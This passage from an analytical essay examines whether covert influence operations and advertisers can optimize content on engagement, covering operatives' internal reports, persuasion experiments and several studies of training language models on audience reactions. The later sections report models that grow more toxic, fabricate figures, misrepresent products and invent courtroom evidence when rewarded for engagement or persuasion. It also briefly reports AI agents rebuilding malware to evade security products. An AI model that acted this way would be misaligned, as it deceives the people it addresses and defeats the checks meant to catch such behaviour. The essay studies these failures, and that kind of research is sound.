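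Covert work makes this kind of exaggeration easy, because an operation that hides its role in an event from the public also leaves little evidence for its own superiors. A manager in Russia who sees a photograph of graffiti in Buenos Aires can't easily find out who painted it. If the manager rewards reports of graffiti, employees can claim credit for graffiti they found in the Argentine news.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", looked like the work of a firm for hire. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its staff polished articles under the names of seven invented journalists, wrote to editors and drafted internal reports. They got almost 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, and the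 operation's separate batches of social media comments did no better. A firm could truthfully tell its client that it had published in an outlet with nearly two million followers, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people read the article. The published accounts don't include the internal reports, so outsiders don't know whether the operation made such a claim.

Chinese operators have documented their work in similar ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers an operation whose staff used ChatGPT for a performance review about how they had set up and run it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that had the model write and polish its work reports.

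Suppose a head office wants to learn from such reports and pays two teams to promote the same message. For each euro, the first team brings in 10 real views. The second brings in 2 real views and adds 48 from its own fake accounts. The head office sees only the totals, and each month it divides the budget in proportion to the views each team reported the month before.

| Month | Share of the budget going to the second team | Views reported per euro | Real views per euro |
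|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 83% | 43 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 96% | 48 | 2.3 |

The head office is using its metrics to change the campaign, and this feedback loop is making the campaign worse. This is overoptimization, whether or not views change minds. If the head office also tells the first team to copy the second team's writing, it will spread the style that real readers like less. Removing the fake views would reverse the ranking, but an auditor would need access to the accounts to do this, and the second team controls them.

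This pattern fits the Malaysian dashboard, the Social Design Agency's reports and some of Dark Clark's claims, although investigators have not shown in any of these cases that a false number led a superior to make a bad decision. There are also more ordinary explanations for all the report writing. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that Dark Clark's "underlings" were using AI to do less work, as other people do. AI companies are also bound to see more report writing than data analysis, because chatbots are well suited to polishing reports, while platforms supply their own statistics pages. The Chinese unit told its superiors that it had experimented with AI models on its own computers, and OpenAI would not have been able to see anything it did with them.

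The table grades the main operations on what their records support and lists what a higher grade would require. Press coverage is not a separate grade level because it is neither output nor engagement.

| Operation | What the records support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Measured engagement and probably changed content because of it | The reports on its pages, and instructions that cite them |
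| Social Design Agency | Measured output and collected press coverage | Instructions to writers based on readers' reactions |
| Bangladeshi video operation | Measured nothing | Any sign that the operator consulted YouTube's statistics |
| Anthropic's 2025 network | Measured output | Decisions based on how its own posts did |
| GoLaxy | Claimed to adapt content in real time | Records from a live campaign |
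| Cyber special operations | Measured engagement | The reason for the new hashtag |
| Malaysian platform | Measured engagement, at least partly its own | Figures without the fake accounts |
| Central African operation | Measured output, by scoring staff articles | Any research on listeners |
| Dark Clark | Collected press coverage and reports of events | The full reports, and the superior's replies |
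| Bogus Bylines | Wrote internal reports with unknown contents | The reports |

There is no evidence that any of these operations ran a controlled test. The Internet Research Agency, the oldest of them, is the only one that probably changed its content because of engagement, and it worked without generative AI. More recent operators may also have learned from engagement, but the evidence about them is more limited. A criminal investigation had access to the agency's internal communications, while most of the recent cases rest on fragments that one AI company happened to see.

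### Where money is the feedback

Fraudsters measure more than any of the political operations, and their measures are closer to their goals. In OpenAI's "Date Bait" case, the romance scam probably run from Cambodia, the scammers posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. They used links in the conversation to identify where each person had come from, and their daily reports listed every victim, the employees responsible and an estimate of how much more money the scammers could take. They also tracked the performance of separate departments for finding people, talking to them and supervising the work.

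These departments could game their numbers too. The one that finds people could meet a target by passing on 1,000 names instead of 500, most of them people with no interest in a dating agency. Its figures would double, but if total payments stayed the same, the amount received per name would fall by half, and a supervisor could see this within weeks. The estimates of what each victim might pay are easy to exaggerate, but they can also be checked against the money that arrives. A political operation has no comparable check, because no accounts record when a reader changes their mind.

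Even when a scam measures its results in money, its internal reports aren't reliable in every respect. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. Here too, employees were writing for supervisors. The records show that the scammers measured their results, but not that they rewrote their advertisements in response, though they had a strong reason to. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a different scam network, also apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing procedures faster and more accurate instead of building new ones around it.

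The best-documented case of publishers changing political content because of engagement involves people with no political aim. In 2016, residents of Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran more than a hundred websites about American politics to earn advertising income. For the BuzzFeed News article *How Teens in the Balkans Are Duping Trump Supporters with Fake News*, Silverman and Alexander (2016) interviewed some of the young people who ran the sites. The interviewees said they had tried left-wing content and articles supporting Bernie Sanders, but focused on articles supporting Donald Trump because nothing else did as well on Facebook. These publishers themselves gave engagement as the reason for the change, which the Internet Research Agency's records fall just short of showing. They had no client to impress, and any exaggeration would have been clear from their advertising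 payments.

Pages that publish AI-generated images work similarly. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 such images. Some sent visitors to websites full of advertisements, and others tried to sell products that didn't exist or to collect personal details. One AI-generated image was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with about 40 million views. Many of the Pages posted variations on a few themes, such as improbable wood carvings and children with cakes they had supposedly made. One would expect this repetition if people were copying whatever had worked before. But DiResta and Goldstein saw only the posts, so they couldn't tell whether the people running each Page had studied its metrics or just imitated other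 Pages.

For a page that earns money from advertising, engagement is close to the real goal. A view brings in income whether the viewer is charmed, angry or fooled, so it hardly matters whether the viewer believes the content, as it would to a propagandist. These pages also have much larger audiences than most political operations, and their operators can judge success by the income they receive instead of a report that an employee could inflate. If anyone outside the advertising industry is running the sort of large-scale optimization that Schroeder and colleagues fear, it is more likely to be spammers than state propagandists.

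Only one feedback loop in Anthropic's report was really automatic, and Russian hackers ran it. Their AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, when one had, rebuilt the malware and checked again. The agents could do this with little human help because the result was quick, unambiguous and hard for anyone in the group to misreport. A propagandist's software could count shares just as quickly, but there is no comparable check for whether someone in Lima now thinks less of Ukraine.

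## Does content that engages people also change their minds?

An operator who can't measure whether posts make people in Lima think less of Ukraine can still make the posts more persuasive by optimizing for likes, as long as the posts people like are also the ones that persuade them. Engagement might track persuasion because people react to posts that affect them. The two might also be unrelated, in which case choosing the most-liked post would be no better than choosing at random. Or most reactions might come from people who already agree, and the posts they like might not persuade anyone else.

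Suppose 10,000 people see each of two posts criticizing a hospital's managers. Of them, 2,000 already dislike the managers and 8,000 have no firm opinion. The first post is angry. It gets 300 likes from the critics and 40 from everyone else, and it changes 40 minds. The second is calmer. It gets 60 likes from the critics and 80 from everyone else, and it changes 160 minds. The angry post gets more likes, 340 to 140, but the calmer one persuades four times as many people. An operator who looks only at total likes will write more angry posts.

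### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best-known study of whether a covert campaign changed minds is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling company YouGov surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans in April 2016, in October and again after the election. The respondents had agreed to share their Twitter account details, so the researchers could estimate how many of the agency's posts each person might have seen and compare that number with changes in the person's attitudes and with how they voted. They found no meaningful relationship with either.

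One reason may be that the posts reached a narrow audience. The one percent of users who received 70 percent of the exposure would be only about 15 people in a sample this size. *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, a release from CSMaP, the New York University center behind the research, reports that strong Republicans were exposed to roughly nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats and independents. The agency favored Donald Trump, so much of its output went to people who were likely to vote for him anyway. From their likes, the agency could have learned how to please Trump's supporters, but not how to win over anyone else.

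The study is good evidence against large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones. If researchers split 1,500 people into two equal groups and compare how they voted, they have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. If they also question the same people beforehand, and those answers account for four fifths of the variation in votes, the detectable difference falls to about 3 points. That is still larger than the effect of a typical political advertisement, and the uneven exposure in this study makes small effects even harder to detect.

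Nobody assigned the posts at random, either. People who followed the agency's accounts differed from people who didn't, and strong Republicans had little room to become more favorable to Trump. The study covers only Twitter, but the agency also ran Facebook groups and Instagram accounts. It also compares people who saw more posts with people who saw fewer, not popular posts with unpopular ones, so it can't establish whether the agency's most engaging posts were also its most persuasive.

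### What campaigns gain by testing for persuasion

Ordinary election campaigns also struggle to persuade people, but they can openly ask voters what they think. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments from American elections with nine new ones. Its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Some messages could still work better than others even if the average effect is zero, and the size of those differences determines how much testing can achieve.

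Broockman later helped to measure them in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 video ads from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent was randomly assigned to watch either one of the ads or an unrelated video, such as a warning about texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes every experiment of this kind that Swayable ran in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the other four did the analysis.

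The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the election. After separating real differences between ads from chance, Hewitt and colleagues found that the true effects had a standard deviation about half as large as the average effect, so an ad that is 50 percent more or less effective than average is not unusual.

These figures make it possible to estimate what an operator would gain by choosing on engagement instead. If persuasion and engagement both follow bell curves, the expected effect of the chosen ad is

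average effect + r × m × σ,

where r is the correlation between engagement and persuasion, σ is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, and m again depends on how many ads there are to choose from (about 1.54 for ten). The table applies the formula to ten ads. All its figures are in percentage points, and the 2018 standard deviation is the corrected one from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

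| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | Effect of chosen ad if r = 1 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0 | If r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the correlation between engagement and persuasion is 0.3, choosing the most engaging of ten presidential ads adds about 0.1 points, while choosing with a perfect test of persuasion adds about 0.5. Producing more ads doesn't make up for the weak measure, because even the most engaging of 1,000 would have an expected effect of about 1.1 points, less than the best of ten chosen with a perfect test. If engagement comes mainly from people who already agree, the correlation could be negative, in which case optimizing for engagement would make the campaign less persuasive.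 Hewitt and colleagues didn't record engagement, so their data can't be used to tell which column is closest to the truth.

Real tests of persuasion are imperfect because small differences between ads take very large samples to detect. Distinguishing an ad after which 50.3 percent of people support a candidate from one after which 50.0 percent do would take about 436,000 respondents per ad, by the formula used earlier for response rates. Swayable's presidential tests had an average of 717. Asking respondents about their party and ideology beforehand makes the comparison more precise, but a campaign will still often pick the wrong ad.

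Hewitt and colleagues allowed for such mistakes when they simulated the value of testing. They assumed that untested advertising costs $200 per vote gained, an ad costs $15,000 to make and each survey respondent costs $2.50. Under these assumptions, campaigns should spend roughly 10 to 13 percent of their media budget on testing. A campaign with $1 million would then gain 1,581 more votes than without testing, an increase of about a third. One with $5 million would gain 15,197 more, or about 60 percent. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford better tests and then show the winning ad to more people. A covert operation with a tiny audience would therefore gain little from a more persuasive message.

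The simulations depend on the assumption that differences between ads shrink in proportion to the ads' effects when ordinary viewers see them outside a survey. Nobody has properly tested this. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that effects in surveys are about 100 times those in the field, so a gain of half a point in a survey would amount to roughly one extra vote for every 20,000 people. Some ads may also make a strong impression that fades quickly, while others work slowly, and a survey taken immediately after viewing would favor the first kind.

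The experiments also provide a hint about whether engaging ads persuade people. Research assistants recorded features of each ad, such as whether it was positive or negative, tried to provoke anger or enthusiasm, or presented new facts. In 39 comparisons across elections, only one feature had a statistically significant effect on persuasion in the same direction each time. Ads that viewers might call pushy improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but they didn't consistently change voting intentions. Features that worked in 2018 often didn't work in 2020. Provoking anger is one of the more reliable ways to get engagement, but it didn't reliably persuade viewers.

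### Who reacts, and to what

The evidence on anger comes from an experiment on Twitter's ranking software, which in 2023 chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the software would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

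The software strongly favored angry political tweets. Participants rated the political tweets it chose 0.75 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological set. If the ratings followed bell curves, a political tweet from the software's set would be rated angrier than one from the chronological set about 70 percent of the time. Both sets were available to the same people, so the difference can't be due simply to people following angry accounts.

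When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the political tweets chosen by the software 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, although they slightly preferred its selections overall. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the software ranked their tweets by engagement. People's behavior can therefore conflict with their considered judgment, at least on politics, and an operator who sees only clicks will follow the behavior. The difference in ratings is modest, however, and some participants may have said they disliked angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer.

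Participants did report feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the software chose than after reading the chronological tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side. Engaging content may therefore strengthen feelings people already have without converting anyone. That would help an operator who wants to divide a country, but not one who wants to win votes from the other side. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet immediately after participants read it, so the feelings may not have lasted. They cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking software had no significant effect on how users felt about the other party.

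Asking people what they want didn't produce a politically neutral measure either. When the researchers selected the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, the selection contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the participant's opponents stayed about the same.

None of this shows who liked a post. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) linked engagement on Facebook and Twitter to posts about political opponents, but had no data on who was reacting. *Troll and divide*, a study of the language of troll accounts, draws on earlier findings that people are far more likely to share political content within their own political group.

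Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American X users about their values, such as tradition or concern for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts those users saw. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their own values. The average correlation between users' stated values and those of the posts they reacted to was 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply in order to argue.

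The finding about replies is tentative because replies made up only 6.8 percent of the reactions the researchers recorded, which would be about 65 of the 961 reactions they could analyze. If the pattern holds, a total of likes and replies counts both approval from people who agree and objections from people who disagree, and neither shows that anyone has changed their mind. X's software may add to the problem by giving a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so a post that starts arguments can reach many more people without persuading any of them.

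On the available evidence, engagement is probably a poor guide to persuasion, though no study here has measured the correlation directly. Engagement would be a much better measure of success for an operator whose goal didn't depend on persuading people.

### When attention is the goal

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian-aligned campaign that invents stories and pays social media influencers to spread them until ordinary users repeat them. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) studied 11 of the campaign's false stories that appeared between July 2023 and December 2024. Each claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, Olena Zelenska, had made an extravagant purchase, such as a yacht, a Bugatti or Cartier jewelry.

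The odd details made the stories easy to trace. Almost nobody mentioned Zelenskyy and Bugatti together before the campaign did, and it is hard to discuss the story without using both words. For each story, Warren and colleagues calculated the share of all posts on X about the couple that contained its keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after. They did the same for Google searches, using the search company's published index of interest in each term. They then estimated

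share in a given week = the story's average share before release + the change in that week + error.

The change is an average across the 11 stories. To find out whether the stories increased talk of corruption or replaced older accusations, the researchers also had a language model classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple. The model agreed with human coders on about 73 percent of a test sample.

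| Share of posts or searches about the couple | Before release | Week of release | Following week | Two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | up 7.6 points | up 0.9 points | no clear change |
| Posts implying corruption | 10.2% | up 6.8 points | no clear change | no clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | up 5.3 points | up 2.5 points | up 0.8 points |

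People posted about the couple on X roughly 75,000 times a day, so a story's keywords would have appeared in about 40,000 posts in its first week. In the interview Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate such a share of a conversation. The stories mostly added to the talk of corruption instead of displacing other accusations. Each one faded quickly, but the campaign kept releasing new ones. Over the 78 weeks, corruption took up about 10 percent more of the conversation than it otherwise would have.

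These are large effects for a covert campaign, and the searches suggest that real people were paying attention. The results on X were similar or stronger after removing the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be automated. The method assumes that nothing else made people talk about the couple's finances at the same time. The sample is also small, at eleven stories, and would exclude any that nobody noticed. A rise in keywords doesn't mean that people believed a story, since somebody who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking whether it is true, and a post debunking the purchase contains the same words.

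Warren and colleagues argue that belief may not matter. They cite research in which American legislators tended to follow the topics their supporters discussed on Twitter. A legislator who sees supporters constantly discussing corruption in Ukraine may conclude that they oppose aid, whether or not they do. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated one of the campaign's stories, and that the campaign produced stories twice as fast in early 2026 as a year earlier.

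The skeptics' objection to engagement is much weaker if an operator's goal is attention, because even an angry reply from a critic counts as success. The operator still has to discount fake accounts and consider who is paying attention, since a legislator is unlikely to care about excitement among people who can't vote. But optimizing for engagement could bring this operator much closer to its goal than it would bring an operator who needs to persuade people. Warren and colleagues don't show that Storm-1516 optimized for engagement. It may have produced 11 similar stories because it learned from the success of the earlier ones, or because it planned to keep calling Zelenskyy corrupt whatever the response. Its reach also depended on influencers who already had followers.

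The researchers use the same argument to question studies that found no effect on opinion. If a false story reduced support for aid by 2 points among people who saw the original post and by 1.5 points among people who heard the story from a friend, a study comparing the two groups would find a difference of only half a point and miss most of the drop in support. This is a weakness in comparisons like the one Eady and colleagues made, but it shows only that a larger effect could have gone undetected. Nobody has measured the second-hand effect, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that linking the stories to a change in attitudes would be difficult.

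It is also risky to infer a campaign's goal from what it achieved. If attracting attention counts as success, few campaigns that get noticed could fail. At least some Russian planners wanted more than attention. The Social Design Agency had a target for American public opinion on Ukraine, and a week of posts about Bugattis would have served that aim only if it eventually changed how people answered polls.

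## Does optimizing for an audience make content less truthful?

Storm-1516 invented its false stories about Zelenskyy. But an operator who begins with accurate posts could also end up publishing false ones, if false versions draw a better response and the operator uses that response to choose what to publish next. Several teams have tested this by optimizing texts or models on an audience's reactions and checking what else changed. Some used reactions from millions of real website visitors, and others used language models simulating people.

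### What clicks select for

Upworthy, an American website that reached about 50 million people a month in 2014, tested headlines for nearly everything it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of its A/B tests in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Each test compared clicks on different headlines and images for the same article. *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a study of the same archive, describes an early success in which the founders renamed a video whose title gave only the speaker's name and subject. Under the new title, "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", the video drew 17 million views. The new title isn't false, but it attracts clicks by withholding information.

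*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the archive to measure how negative words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful" affect click rates, across 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views. In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39 percent to about 1.42. By the formula used earlier for response rates, confirming a difference that small between two headlines would take about 2.1 million views of each. The average headline got about 3,800, so Upworthy's editors couldn't have learned from any single test that negative words raise clicks, but picking winners thousands of times would still have pushed them toward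 using more of them.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests in the archive, run between June 2013 and January 2014, probably didn't assign headlines at random, because software that stored copies of pages served only one version at a time. They advise researchers to leave these tests out. Robertson and colleagues published before the correction, so their sample probably includes some of these tests. The fault gave negative headlines no obvious advantage, so it is more likely to have added noise to the result than to have created it.

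A negative headline can be accurate, and the archive doesn't record whether the winning headlines described their articles fairly. The tests show that selecting for clicks can change the tone of what a publisher produces without anyone deciding to change it. Later Upworthy stories also had lower click rates than earlier ones, and Facebook eventually changed its ranking software to show fewer headlines of this kind.

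Meta has gone further and trained a model on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta had records from advertisers who had run several texts with the same picture and the same target audience, so it could compare wordings without the differences in audience that made the Fish Food tweets hard to interpret. The team trained a reward model to predict which of two texts got the higher click rate, then trained the language model against it, with a KL penalty. This is essentially RLHF with Facebook users' clicks in place of contractors' judgments. The team also had to penalize length, because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

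For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that only imitated well-written ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 percent to 3.3 percent, although the data are consistent with a gain anywhere from less than 1 percent to 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads.

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, don't report whether the ads became less accurate. They note that optimizing for clicks might make ads less creative or less faithful to an advertiser's preferred tone, but they don't mention truth. They also acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Two restraints may have kept the ads truthful, and few covert campaigns have either. An advertiser had to approve each text before Facebook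 showed it, and a business that lies about its own products risks complaints and lawsuits.

### Rewriting posts for engagement

An operator can optimize a model's posts without retraining it. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) gave a model its own earlier posts and had it write more engaging ones, without changing its weights. The experiment used language models in place of human readers. Over repeated rounds the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, meaning more insulting or aggressive, though nobody had asked for that. This is the closest laboratory match to an operator who looks at yesterday's statistics before writing today's posts, and to the near-term swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Because the problem develops only in use, a developer could miss it when testing a model before release. The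 experiment measured toxicity rather than truthfulness, so it doesn't show whether the posts became less truthful.

*RLNVR* describes an attempt to train a model on real engagement. Its two developers collected Bluesky posts that shared news articles and adjusted each post's engagement for what its author usually received. They rewarded a very small model, with half a billion parameters, for writing posts that resembled the successful ones. The adjustment addresses part of the Fish Food problem, since it keeps a large account's ordinary posts from counting as successes. But no audience saw the model's posts, so the reward measured only their similarity to past successes.

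In the first training run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps (updates to the model), but after 100 steps every post was just the article's title and a link. The developers added penalties for repetition and similar faults, and the model started repeating its instructions, apparently because anything more creative risked several penalties at once. They got more usable posts after weakening the penalties and giving the model harder, more varied tasks.

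One post that the developers present as an improvement is about DoorDash buying Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, for $3.9 billion. The post wrongly says that DoorDash received an offer from Deliveroo, and adds that the price is "like buying 3.9 billion cookies". The untrained model had made the same mistake, so training didn't cause it, but the reward didn't favor correcting it either.

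### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University, measures whether texts become less faithful to their sources. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. In each task, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. They used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

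OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. One published example is Dorothy, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog. The model being trained wrote two versions of each text. Each audience member read both, commented on them and chose one, without seeing the source.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular version and trained the model to imitate the one most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict each person's comments on the two versions. Comments can show which sentence made a pitch better, which a vote alone can't. Text feedback did somewhat better on average, although not for every model and task.

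In the reported results, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist language. A 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behavior.

The gains in these pairs are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so "6.3 percent" means the trained model's pitch won 56.3 percent of the time. Two of the three pairs also combine results from different experiments. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The gain in votes comes from Llama, but the side effects paired with it come from Qwen. The table below matches each gain with the side effects from the same experiment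 and gives the rates behind the percentages. "Unsupported figures" are numbers that don't appear in the source, which is how El and Zou define disinformation.

| Model, task and training method | Contests won | Fault | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.4% | +6% |
| Llama, sales, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
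| Qwen, elections, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.0% | +22% |
| Llama, elections, text feedback | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Qwen, social media, text feedback | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Llama, social media, text feedback | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation is from about 23 pitches to 27 out of 1,024, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The 189 percent rise is from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Llama's posts, however, became more popular while containing fewer unsupported figures.

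### How far to trust the simulated results

El and Zou had GPT-4o look for the faults three times and report how much the answers varied. That measures the judge's consistency, but not how much the rates would change if the models wrote a new set of texts. El and Zou also repeated the whole study with a second simulated audience and scored the untrained models again, which gives some idea of that change. Untrained Llama put unsupported figures in 7.8 percent of its social media posts the first time and 5.9 percent the second. Neither audience's feedback affected the untrained model, so the difference is probably chance. It is bigger than most of the changes in truthfulness that they attribute to training.

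The AI judge's definition of disinformation is also narrow. It includes a correct number that the model remembered from elsewhere, but not an invented quotation. One trained model's post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. Another trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description didn't mention the material. People who checked the judge agreed with it on 18 of 20 texts for each measure of truthfulness, but even a small error rate matters because faults are rare. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest pitches would produce about ten false alarms per 1,024, compared with the 23 pitches by untrained Llama that GPT-4o flagged.

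El and Zou tested one of their results on people by showing 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9 percent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than El and Zou's calculation suggests, because 19 people judged each pair and their tastes probably overlapped, but it is still a good sign that the simulation captured what appeals to shoppers. Like the simulated audience, the participants couldn't check what a watch case was made of. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

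Each member of the second simulated audience had only an age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of a biography. The trained models kept their advantage with this audience, but the side effects were less consistent. The measured fault became more common in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by an average of 18 percent, and populist language by 19 percent. Unsupported figures in campaign speeches didn't rise on average, and in social media posts the average increase was 9 percent instead of 71. El and Zou suggest that exaggeration and populism appeal to almost everyone, while the other faults depend more on the audience.

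Their experiments are good evidence that competing for an audience can make a model less truthful, particularly in Qwen's social media posts. They don't show that this always happens, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Rewarding a change of belief

Falsehood might seem to be a symptom of optimizing the wrong thing. If an operator could reward persuasion itself instead of likes, perhaps the model would learn to argue better. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested this with historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They used 1,221 cases from between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence, and kept 100 for testing. One model played the prosecutor. Another played a juror, who gave a probability of guilt after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward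 was

juror's final belief in guilt − juror's starting belief + 0.1 × a score for correct formatting.

An auditor can check every claim against the fixed list of evidence, which is a big advantage over most studies of persuasion. Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 persuasion strategies and counted 11 of them as illegitimate. Some of those 11 distort the facts, and others pressure the listener. A language model then checked each game for each illegitimate strategy.

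Training made the two Qwen models much more persuasive, which was its goal. They argued to a skeptical juror who started out 10 percent sure of guilt. Before training, the smaller model raised that belief by 49 percentage points and the larger by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96 percent on average.

The illegitimate strategies that grew the most were inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, and telling the juror what to conclude, which Wei and colleagues call belief coercion. The number of different illegitimate strategies per game rose by more than 25 percent, and invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end, nearly every game against the skeptical juror contained an invented claim, as did 73 percent of games with a neutral juror, so the small base rates that weaken El and Zou's results are not a problem here.

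In one case, two men stood accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The models also invented more in two settings they hadn't trained on, one with a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and the other with a nutritionist advising a patient.

To find out which strategies earned a high reward, Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and the prosecutor's instructions. The three strategies that became more common were among those most closely associated with a high final belief in guilt, as were some legitimate ones, including logical argument. The models could therefore have earned a high reward honestly, but they mostly did not, perhaps because inventing a witness is easier than building a good argument from weak evidence.

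The juror's instructions made it unusually safe for the prosecutor to invent evidence. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave things out, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". The juror couldn't see the list of evidence, and there was no defense lawyer to challenge inventions such as the pub's video system. The prosecutor was told to be honest, but the reward didn't depend on honesty. The experiment therefore shows what happens when false claims are rewarded and nobody can punish them, but real audiences are seldom that trusting.

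### Whether the inventions were deliberate

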